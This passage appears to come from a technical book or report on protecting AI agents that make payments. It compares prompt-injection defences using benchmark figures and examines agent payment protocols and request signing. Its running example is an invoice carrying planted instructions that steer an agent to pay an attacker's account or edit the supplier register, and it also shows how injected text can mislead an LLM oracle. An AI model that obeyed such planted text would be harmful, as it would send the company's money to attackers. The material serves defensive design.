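Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks, using an agent built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and another instance of GPT-4.1 as the oracle. The table includes *utility under attack*, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes while an attack is present.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
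|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Classifier for planted instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing every deferred effect | Similar to Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The agent completed only a few more ordinary tasks with Kairos than without it, and each configuration ran once, so the difference is probably due to chance. The improvement under attack is larger, plausibly because an agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task, and Kairos sends it a notice to return to that task.

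Progent, which tests conditions on each tool call, stopped fewer attacks than Kairos. CaMeL, which tracks values through an interpreter, stopped more than Kairos but completed less than half as many ordinary tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Progent and CaMeL because nobody was available during the tests to approve the actions they blocked, while Kairos had a language model that could make exceptions.

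Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by multiplying benign utility by the share of attacks that fail. Kairos scores 82.8% and Progent 69.2%. This measure gives too little weight to security for a company that makes large payments, because one successful attack can cost more than many unfinished tasks. However, no attack succeeded against either Kairos or CaMeL in AgentDojo's banking tasks.

The last row of the table shows that the fixed policy accounts for nearly all the security. Deferral and the oracle recover the ordinary work that the policy alone would block. Hempel and colleagues switched off both at once, so the test can't show how much of the recovery comes from waiting and how much from having a model that makes exceptions. An oracle that answered at once might do almost as well on AgentDojo. They acknowledge that no existing benchmark includes attacks made up of individually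 legitimate steps, which is the case deferral is meant for.

The tests also left out the microVM and the proxy. AgentDojo's tools are simulations in memory, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy stated which tools were reversible and which argument contained the destination. At the real boundary, Kairos would have to infer this from files and web requests, and some rules that are easy to write for tools would be impossible to express. The security results are therefore evidence for the decision rule and the oracle, but the case for confinement depends on the design rather than on these tests.

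In separate measurements, the real boundary added only about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a web request. Calls to the oracle increased the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 17.7% on ordinary tasks. The increase was fairly small because the monitor released 83% of effects in those tasks without consulting the oracle.

### When later steps need the held effect

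Kairos did less well on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to adjust its plan as it finds new information. With an agent built on GPT-4o, Kairos cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. Without an attack, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%. With Progent, attack success was also 1.7%, but the agent completed only 5.8% of tasks under attack and 6.7% without one. The figures for Progent and the undefended agent come from the AgentDyn paper.

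The loss grows with the number of holds. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. If a stand-in reply confirms a calendar entry, for example, a later step that looks up the entry will find nothing.

Releasing an effect doesn't make its values trusted. If the oracle allows an email to an address taken from an untrusted document, Kairos will still defer the next email to that address. Hempel and colleagues suggest letting one release cover later effects that use the same data and go to the same destination. This would reduce holds, but an attacker who got one effect released could then send others to that destination.

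### Misleading the oracle

The oracle can't judge a commit hook without reading it, and the attacker may have written it. A language model in this role is therefore exposed to prompt injection too. Kairos marks untrusted text as data and gives the oracle no tools. It also labels each value with its source, such as "the bill", instead of the word "untrusted", which models tend to treat as a verdict. If the oracle's answer is unreadable or the call to it fails, Kairos refuses the effect.

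These precautions didn't stop every attack in AutoDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which a language model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, 8.8% of 389 attacks succeeded with Kairos and 52.4% with no defence. Progent did about equally well, with an attack success rate of 7.7% and slightly lower benign utility.

The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The clerk's request, "Pay this invoice", has the same weakness. The agent has to take the payment details from the invoice, so an oracle could easily treat the new bank account as authorised by the clerk.

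A determined attacker would probably do better than 8.8%, since AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Someone who knew the oracle's model and instructions could practise against a copy. Hempel and colleagues mention giving the oracle untrusted content only in restricted forms, such as numbers or dates, which would leave less room for persuasion. But a wrong account number has the same form as a correct one, so this restriction wouldn't help the oracle tell them apart.

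An explicit rule is a better defence in the invoice case. The oracle decides only on effects that the monitor defers, and it can't overturn a refusal, so a rule against paying accounts outside the supplier register would hold however persuasive the invoice was. Hempel and colleagues left such rules out of the benchmark policies because they didn't want the results to reflect their own knowledge of the attacks.

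### Previews and dry runs

A *dry run* is a simpler way to get evidence early. The gateway requests a report of what an action would do, such as a list of the files a clean-up command would delete, without the tool carrying it out. This needs no copy of the project, and a person can read the result. But it relies on the tool to report accurately. The `validate_patch` tool from the previous section could omit its deletion of a system file. The files may also change between the dry run and the real run.

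A gateway can predict the effects of tool calls itself, as the monitor built by Solko-Breslin and colleagues does, but the prediction is only as good as the gateway's model of each tool. *POLAR* (2026) describes a more limited check, which compares a planned sequence of tool calls with the current state but doesn't simulate the complete state afterwards. This check can find that a file in the plan doesn't exist, but it may miss harm that appears only in the combined result of the calls.

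Staging runs the real program on a copy and records what it changes. This takes more work, but it also catches effects that the program's author concealed or didn't expect. In one test case in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a clean-up command that stays inside its permitted folder, so a sandbox would allow it. Cordon runs the command on a copy, counts the deletions and discards them all because there are more than the policy permits.

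For an email, a dry run and staging offer about the same information. Both can show the recipient and the text, but not what the recipient will do with the message.

### Treating a task as one transaction

Databases have long grouped changes into *transactions*, which take effect completely or not at all. Cordon applies this idea to an agent's task. It makes local changes in a copy, puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox, and records which results contributed to which later ones. When the task is ready to take effect, or *commit*, Cordon checks everything together:

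commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and C combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. E is the set of external effects, all of which must still be in the outbox. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

Checking the whole task can reveal a leak that no single call shows. Suppose an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them and sends the summary to colleagues on Slack. Each step is normal for the job. Cordon keeps a record linking the Slack message to the logs through the summary, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.

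Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, each with several tool calls. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, detected another 5 too late and missed 26. The workflows came from five types of risk that Cordon's own rules address, so the perfect score mainly shows that those rules work as intended. With automatic approval, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

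Cordon also undid the local file changes from 15 failed runs, taking a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions, and the agent could resume in 12 of the 15 runs.

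Unlike Kairos, Cordon sits where the harness runs its tools. It therefore has the tool's name and arguments, but its guarantees don't cover plug-ins or services whose effects it can't observe. To save time, the prototype leaves the `.git` folder out of the snapshots it uses to detect what a command has changed. Git keeps its hooks in that folder by default, so the prototype might miss a hook that a command added there.

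### Compensation after the event

Some systems let actions take effect and try to reverse them if the task goes wrong. The method comes from *sagas*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. Each step has a compensating step, and after a failure the system runs these in reverse order. *POLAR* describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM generates the compensating steps when it builds the workflow, and STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes them.

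Compensation works for a hotel booking, perhaps with a cancellation fee, but not for a sent email. A second email that asks the recipient to ignore the first may prevent a misunderstanding, but it can't make the recipient forget a confidential figure. A company can change a leaked password, but a leaked customer list stays accurate, and the company can't find out how many copies exist.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with holding by sorting effects into classes:

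| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel booking | Atomix makes the booking at once | Atomix cancels the booking |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix stores the change for later | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that it is in a queue | Atomix never sends it |

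Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a later step failed or the agent chose another plan. Compensation alone let 400 of them through, while Atomix blocked them all. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent. When the researchers deliberately put email in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent.

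A company that uses such a system therefore has to classify each tool correctly, and payments are easy to misclassify. Atomix has an optional fourth class for services, such as certain payment services, that carry out a repeated request only once. Calls in this class run immediately, like reversible ones. But protection against paying twice doesn't help recover money sent to the wrong account, so the clerk's payment belongs in the irreversible class.

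Atomix also doesn't judge whether an action is right. It releases held effects when the task is complete and no earlier work can still conflict with it. A payment to the attacker's account would meet both conditions, so Atomix would release it unless the company added its own check first.

Repairing the damage later also requires good records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and the reversal of external effects as even rarer. Suppose the company finds out in March that someone altered the supplier register in January. To recover the money, it first needs to know which payments used the altered entry. It can find them only if the agent's software recorded where the account number came from for each payment.

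Even a gate that holds every irreversible effect can't guarantee that two of them succeed together. If the bank transfer and the confirmation email are both waiting, Atomix has to release one first, and the other may then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the outside services could prevent this, by supporting a joint commit, and ordinary email servers don't. If the email goes first and the transfer fails, the supplier gets confirmation of a payment that never arrives. The clerk's company should release the transfer first and hold the email until the bank confirms that it has booked the payment.

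## What is checked before an agent's payment goes through?

A payment gateway receives the payee, the amount and some evidence of authorisation in fields it can already process, so nobody has to write rules to interpret them. How much harm its mistakes do depends on the payment method. Several companies can still stop or reverse a card payment after the agent submits it, but an instant bank transfer is final within seconds. Holding a payment until the end of a task gives the company more time, but somebody still has to decide whether to release it.

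### Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins

Suppose the supplier accepts cards and the clerk's agent pays the €480 invoice that way. The payment goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The supplier's payment processor asks the *issuer*, the bank that issued the company's card, to reserve €480 | The processor, the card network or the issuer |
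| Capture | The supplier collects the reserved money, often when it ships the goods | The supplier, by cancelling the order |
| Settlement | The banks move the money, and the processor pays the supplier | The processor, by holding back the payout |
| Refund | The supplier returns the money | The supplier |
| Dispute | The company asks the issuer to reverse the payment, and the supplier can respond with evidence | The issuer, or the card network under its rules |

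The issuer can also challenge a payment by asking the cardholder to confirm it, for example in the bank's app. For online card payments, issuers usually do this through 3-D Secure. If an agent pays the wrong merchant by card, the company has a fair chance of getting the money back.

There are fewer chances to check an instant transfer. In the euro area, the money has to reach the receiving account within ten seconds, so the most useful check comes just before the transfer. In *payee confirmation*, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name given for the payee matches the account holder's. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025.

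The check would probably catch the attacker's account, but only if the payment tool supplies the right name. The tool call at the start of this example contains an account number but no name, so the bank would have nothing to compare. The tool should take the name from the supplier register, because an attacker who can edit the invoice can also change the name on it to match their own account. A mismatch produces only a warning, which the payer may override. An agent could override it to complete its task, so the payment tool should stop and ask the clerk unless the names match.

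A *stablecoin* is a digital token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. The owner's software signs a transfer and a blockchain records it. No bank approves the payment, and no card network handles disputes. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but freezing them does not return the money to the payer.

### AP2 and its signed mandates

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, then announced that it would base specifications for agent payments on AP2 and a Mastercard framework. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes these specifications as still in development, so AP2 is not yet a finished standard.

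AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that every language model is a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on *mandates*, signed statements of what the user has authorised, which ordinary software can verify. The merchant receives a *Checkout Mandate* covering the purchase, and the companies that handle the money receive a *Payment Mandate* covering the payment.

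When the clerk is present, the process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works like this:

1. The supplier's server lists the items and the total in a *checkout* and signs it.
2. The agent fills in both mandates, each with a hash of the signed checkout.
3. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs without a language model, displays the mandates. If the clerk consents, it signs them.
4. The *credential provider*, which manages access to the company's card, verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
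5. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then sends the token to its payment processor.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
7. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same hash of the signed checkout. An attacker who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it for a different basket, because that basket's checkout would have a different hash.

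In AP2, the signing key can belong to either the user or the company that provides the agent. If it belongs to the company, the signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's approval, so the verifier has to trust the company.

Version 0.2 also supports purchases while the user is away. The clerk approves *open* mandates, which contain limits, and the agent later signs *closed* mandates for a particular purchase with its own key. Using the fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an open mandate for the invoice could look like this:

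```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 48000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "(the supplier's merchant ID)",
                     "name": "(the supplier's name)" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open Checkout Mandate)" }
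  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "exp": "(one hour from now)"
}
```

The mandate identifies the payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, but not by an account number. That is enough for a card payment, because the supplier's processor already knows where to send the supplier's money. For a bank transfer, the company that starts the transfer needs its own reliable record of which account belongs to which merchant. If it took the account number from the invoice, it would pay the attacker even though the mandate was valid and named the supplier.

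The specification is also unclear about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example uses `100.50`. It gives no unit for a total budget, where the example is `1000.00`. If one company writes `48000` to mean cents and another reads it as euros, a €480 limit becomes €48,000.

### Restricted tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 for purchases made through assistants such as ChatGPT. It leaves the merchant's existing payment system in place and limits what the merchant can charge. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a payment method in ChatGPT. At checkout, the card details and limits go directly to the merchant's payment processor or card vault, which returns a token. OpenAI forwards the token to the merchant, who uses it to collect the payment.

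In the format of Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the limits for the invoice would be:

```json
"allowance": {
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 48000,
  "currency": "eur",
  "merchant_id": "(the supplier's merchant ID)",
  "checkout_session_id": "(this checkout)",
  "expires_at": "(one hour from now)"
}
```

Adyen, a payment processor, ties the merchant ID to the merchant account that the token can charge. Checkout.com, another processor, requires the assistant's operator to authenticate each token request with a keyed hash and a timestamp, according to its *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Only someone with the shared key can compute this hash, so the processor can tell that the request came from the operator. But the buyer does not sign the request, so anyone investigating a dispute would have to rely on the operator's records of what the buyer approved.

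The token also covers less of the purchase than an AP2 mandate does. It identifies the checkout session but includes no hash of the basket. If the items change during the session and the total stays within the limit, the change could not be detected from the allowance.

Support varies between processors. Worldpay's *ACP delegate token* limits the scheme to guest card payments and doesn't offer 3-D Secure. An issuer that requires the cardholder's confirmation, as is common in Europe for a payment of €480, would presumably decline the payment.

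### The €480 invoice under both schemes

Suppose the clerk has set correct limits for the invoice and left, and text planted in the invoice then leads the agent to attempt something else. To take payment through a card scheme, the attacker needs a merchant account, so the planted text links to the attacker's online shop.

| Attempt | AP2 open mandate | Agentic Commerce Protocol token |
|---|---|---|
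| Pay the attacker's shop | The credential provider refuses, because the shop is not an allowed payee | The processor refuses, because the token works only for the supplier |
| Pay the supplier €4,800 | The credential provider refuses, because the amount is out of range | The processor refuses, because the amount exceeds the maximum |
| Pay the supplier €480 again | Passes if the credential provider doesn't track earlier payments | The processor refuses the used token, but a new token passes |
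| Pay the attacker's shop after the clerk has approved it | Passes | Passes |

AP2 also requires the merchant to check whether it is on the list of allowed merchants. A dishonest merchant would skip this check, so the credential provider itself has to refuse payments to merchants that aren't on the list.

AP2 is weak at preventing a second payment. The agent could use the same open mandate to sign a new closed mandate with the right payee and an amount within range. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has received a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt, but the rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 treats the agent as untrusted. The security guidance assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, which is probably a drafting mistake. Credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

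In an earlier version of AP2, an attacker could replay a mandate or redirect it to another context. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payments* (2026) proposes binding each mandate to its context and allowing it to be used only once, as with other approvals. In version 0.2, a credential provider could apply the single-use rule by accepting only one payment under an open mandate, unless the mandate explicitly permits recurring payments.

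The Agentic Commerce Protocol's single-use limit applies to the token, not the invoice. If the agent opens a new checkout session, the assistant's operator may request another token with the same limits. Under either scheme, an honest supplier would probably stop the duplicate payment, since its records show that the company has already paid invoice 2291.

The payment in the last row passes because a mandate, like any bound approval, protects whatever the clerk approved, even if the payee is wrong. The agent fills in the mandate and can name the attacker's shop as the payee, so the company should have ordinary software fill in that field from its supplier register.

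### Visa's and Mastercard's programmes

Card networks can apply limits without asking merchants to adopt a new protocol. In Visa Intelligent Commerce, an agent gets its own card token, and the user confirms a purchase instruction with a passkey. According to Visa, the agent can then enter the payment credentials in a merchant's ordinary guest checkout.

PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that users can preset spending limits, permitted merchant categories, or prompts for approval. A €480 limit would stop a €4,800 payment. A category limit would stop the payment to the attacker's shop only if the attacker had registered the shop in a different category from the supplier's.

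Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants distinguish approved agents from malicious bots. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes how Visa vets agents before admitting them. An approved agent signs its web requests, and the merchant verifies the signature. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show whether someone has misled it, because a misled agent's signature is still valid.

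Mastercard developed its framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google. According to the FIDO Alliance, the framework lets users authorise and control an agent's actions and is compatible with AP2. Merchants may not have to choose between all these schemes. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* describes a Visa product that accepts payments from several agent protocols and also handles other networks' cards.

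### x402 for payments between machines

Card fees make it impractical to charge a cent for a single web request. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced, is designed for such payments and usually settles them in stablecoins. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went almost unused for decades. Suppose the clerk's agent wants to look up the supplier in a paid company directory:

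1. The agent's software requests the record.
2. The directory's server replies with status 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's *wallet*, the software that holds its signing key, signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server verifies the payment and has it recorded on a blockchain, or uses a *facilitator*, a company that does both.
5. The server returns the record.

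In the common scheme for Ethereum-type blockchains, the signature covers the payer, the recipient, the amount, a period of validity and a single-use number, but not the record the agent is buying. No one in this exchange checks whether the price is reasonable, so the company needs to set a limit in the wallet or the local broker.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites x402's own figure of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days. The count doesn't show how much money moved or how many of the payments came from AI agents.

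Jiang and colleagues modelled x402, AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and a fourth scheme, the Machine Payments Protocol, in Tamarin. This program searches for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule, even when an attacker controls the network and the agent misbehaves. One of their rules for x402 is that a server should deliver only after the blockchain has confirmed the payment. If *tx* is the payment and *i* and *j* are points in time, the rule is

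Served(tx) at i ⇒ Confirmed(tx) at some j < i

x402's specification for the Cardano blockchain breaks this rule. It allows the facilitator to report a payment that is still waiting for confirmation, and only recommends that the server wait. Tamarin found a sequence in which the server delivers the record, the blockchain drops the payment, and the seller gets nothing. Jiang and colleagues then changed the model to reject unconfirmed payments. Tamarin proved that the rule now holds and that confirmed payments still go through.

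Jiang and colleagues checked 86 cases across the four protocols: 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new findings. For each violation they kept, they identified the missing condition, added it to the model and verified the repair. They validated ten representative findings with working attacks, tests of the software or data formats, or traces that follow the specifications. The violations are gaps in specifications, and a careful developer may already have closed some of them in a product.

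Two other papers also report shortcomings in x402. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) tests it against five rules, including that each payment must be tied to its context and each authorisation used only once. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that x402 "is not yet fully secure by construction".

The table compares what each scheme binds and who checks it.

| Scheme | Who signs or approves | What is bound | Who verifies, and when |
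|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The merchant signs the basket; the user, the agent's provider or the agent signs the mandates | Merchant, amount, currency, payment method and basket; expiry is optional | The credential provider before issuing a token, the merchant before completing the order, and the processor before charging |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The assistant's operator authenticates the token request | Merchant, maximum amount, currency, checkout session and expiry | The merchant's processor, when the merchant charges the token |
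| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The user approves an instruction with a passkey | The agent's card token, with any limits on amount and merchant category | The card network, when the payment reaches it |
| x402 | The agent's wallet | Recipient, amount, period of validity and single-use number | The server or facilitator, before delivery |

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to buy toner for the office printer, and a misleading product page leads the agent to choose a cartridge that doesn't fit. The payment still goes through because the shop is genuine, the price is within the limit and every signature is valid. The credential provider can't detect the mistake because it receives only a hash of the basket. The merchant knows what is in the basket, but not which printer the company owns.

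AP2's designers accept that an agent may choose badly and rely on limits to cap the loss. The user can also list the products the agent may buy, and the merchant has to check the basket against that list. This works if the user already knows the right product number, but if the agent has to find it, a misleading page can influence the list too.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AP2 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). They catalogue 48 threats and rate eight as high-risk. Because no complete public deployment existed, they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight, together with mitigations. They also wrote a scanner for developers to check their own systems for these threats.

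One high-risk threat is to poison the agent's context before anyone signs. Aviv and colleagues calculate its score by averaging a conventional severity score with a score for features typical of agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability, and reducing the result slightly because the attack is only a demonstration:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

The high-risk band starts at 7.0. Replaying a mandate has a higher conventional score, 8.9, but its final score is 6.3 or 6.7 because the attack depends less on those features. Replay therefore still matters to a company that mainly worries about paying twice, even though it falls outside the top eight.

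How well these checks work also depends on the design of the deployment. If the buyer's and the merchant's agents use the same tool server, an attacker who controls that server can give both of them the same false price. Their records will then agree, so comparing them won't reveal the fraud. In an online marketplace, the user may approve the marketplace as the merchant without learning which seller will supply the goods. A list of allowed merchants that contains only the marketplace doesn't restrict the choice of seller.

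### Spending caps

A payment provider can limit losses even when it can't judge a purchase. AP2's budget constraint, for example, requires the verifier to add up earlier payments and refuse a new one that would push the total over the budget. The provider has to keep this running total where the agent can't change it.

A cap on each payee doesn't limit total spending if payees can be added. Suppose the company lets its agent pay each of ten suppliers up to €500 a month, which allows €5,000 in total. If an attacker adds an eleventh payee to the list, the total rises to €5,500, even though the €500 cap hasn't changed. Dakota, a payments company, therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee is always allowed.

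An overall ceiling limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. With a monthly ceiling of €5,000, the attacker's €480 payment still goes through if the agent has spent less than €4,520 that month. When several agents share one budget, the provider also has to make sure they can't spend the same remaining money at the same time.

### Who bears the loss

None of these specifications settles who pays when an agent has been misled. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the issuer and others as candidates. AP2 leaves the rules to the payment networks and is designed to supply them with evidence. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hash of the checkout, verify both mandates and match them with the receipts.

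This evidence can count against the victim. If the clerk approved the attacker's shop on the trusted surface, the records will correctly show a valid approval, and the company will find it harder to argue that the payment was unauthorised. The records are less conclusive when the agent acted alone, because the clerk approved only the limits and never saw the final basket.

Under OpenAI's specification, OpenAI is not the merchant of record, the company legally responsible for the sale. The merchant and its payment processor remain responsible for settlement, refunds and chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute). If the wrong toner arrived, the buyer would therefore complain to the shop, even if the assistant had made the mistake.

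Under the EU's rules on payee confirmation for bank transfers, if the payer's bank fails to carry out the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank has to refund it. If the bank gives a warning and the payer continues, the payer generally bears the loss. A company whose payment tool ignores such warnings could therefore lose the €480 and its claim against the bank.

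## What can the receiving service verify for itself?

Payee confirmation works because the receiving bank has the account holder's name on file. A gateway on the company's side doesn't have that record. The receiving service is also the only place to reliably check certain other facts, such as whether another program changed a record a second ago.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes a general argument from such cases. Its main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A faulty disk, a software bug or the network could damage the file, and a perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these risks. The program should therefore read the finished copy back from B's disk, compute a checksum and compare it with the original's checksum at A. Checks along the way can save time by making retries rarer, but the program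 still needs this final comparison to confirm that the copy is correct.

A network at MIT checked data on every link between its gateways, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable without the final comparison. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its own memory, where the link checks didn't apply. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

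An agent's request carries the same risk. Encryption protects the account number on each connection between the harness, the gateway, the tool server and the bank, but it doesn't protect the number from a bug or an attacker inside the tool server.

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and add that designers must identify the ends carefully. In the invoice example, the ends are the bank and the clerk, and the bank has no record of what the clerk wanted.

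### A request to change the supplier's bank details

Many of the defences described so far take the account number from the company's supplier register, so an attacker may prefer to change the register. Suppose the planted text gets the clerk's agent to "update" the supplier's account there before paying. The register is now the receiving service, and a well-protected request to it could look like this:

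```http
PATCH /suppliers/417 HTTP/1.1
Host: register.company.example
Authorization: DPoP (access token)
DPoP: (proof signed with the agent's key)
If-Match: "12"
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(hash of the body):
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "if-match"
   "content-digest");created=...;expires=...;nonce="...";keyid="..."
Signature: sig1=:(signature):

{ "account": "(the attacker's account number)" }
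```

Most requests to business software probably carry only a plain access token. Each of the other headers lets the register verify something more.

### Signing chosen parts of a message

The last two headers follow the standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024). It lets the sender sign only selected parts of a message, because proxies may legitimately change other parts, for example by reordering headers. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts. The sender and the register each write out those parts in the listed order, and the register verifies the signature against its own version. If a proxy has changed the address or the method, the two versions differ and verification fails.

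The signature covers `Content-Digest`, a hash of the body, rather than the body itself, so the register also has to recompute that hash. If it skips this step, someone on the path can replace the account number and leave the old hash in place.

An attacker can change anything outside the list of signed parts without invalidating the signature. If the list left out `if-match`, a compromised proxy could delete that header, and the register would lose the version number it needs for a later check. The register therefore needs its own list of parts that every sender must sign. It should also reject any message whose `nonce`, or single-use value, it has already received, since a copied message has a valid signature too.

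Backman and colleagues warn that a developer may turn off signature verification while fixing a bug and forget to turn it back on. Ordinary tests still pass because every correctly signed request works, so only a test with a bad signature reveals the problem.

A draft by Sheffer (2026) uses these signatures between a company's own programs. Unlike ordinary web encryption, the signatures still protect the traffic when proxies or load balancers decrypt it on the way.

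### Identifying agents on the web

A public website has no prior relationship with most of the agents that visit it. Many sites recognise them by network address or by the name that the agent's software sends, which anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose signatures instead:

1. The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address.
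2. The agent signs each request and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the keys, unless it already has them, and verifies the signature.
4. The website can then log, limit or block requests by that address.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. An operator with a bad reputation can also set up a new address and start again.

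The minimum signature is weak protection for a request that changes something. It has to cover the website's host name and the agent's key address, but not the method, path or body. Someone who copies the signature from a harmless page request could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Agents may sign more of the request, but the draft doesn't require a hash of the body because most automated traffic only fetches pages. The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from the published list, but websites may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies.

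This is enough to decide how many pages a search agent may fetch per minute. The supplier register should require a signature over the whole change and check that the agent has permission to make it.

### Tokens for one service and one sender

Like an MCP server, the register has to check the *audience* field of each access token, which names the service the token is meant for, and reject tokens meant for other services. Otherwise a dishonest calendar service that received the clerk's token could use it to edit suppliers in the register.

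An audience limit doesn't help if a thief takes a token meant for the register and uses it there. *DPoP*, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession (RFC 9449), ties the token to a key. The authorisation server puts a hash of the agent's public key into the token, and the agent's software signs a fresh proof for each request with the private key k:

proof = Sign(k, method, address, time, unique ID, H(token))

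The register checks that the key used to sign the proof matches the one in the token, and that the other values match the request. A token copied from a log file is therefore useless without the private key. DPoP doesn't cover the request body, so the account number still needs the message signature. An attacker who controls the agent doesn't have to steal anything, because the agent's own software will sign the proof.

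In Ganesan's hardware-backed design, the service would make more checks before it issues such a token. Each signature includes a counter that must increase every time. If it hasn't increased, the service assumes that someone has cloned the key and revokes the key. The service also checks how well the agent's machine protects the key, so it could allow reading with a key held in software but require dedicated hardware for publishing a package. It may leave policy decisions to the company's login system, but it always verifies the signatures itself.

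### Permission for one particular change

A token with the scope `suppliers.write` may permit any change to any supplier. *Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) let a token carry structured details instead:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_update",
  "locations": ["https://register.company.example"],
  "actions": ["update"],
  "supplier": "417",
  "fields": ["phone", "address"]
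}]
```

The register would refuse the change of account, because the token permits changes only to the phone number and postal address. The standard defines the format and a few common fields such as `actions`. The register's developers must define `supplier` and `fields` and write the code that enforces them. If that code ignores `fields`, the token works like the broad one even though it looks narrow.

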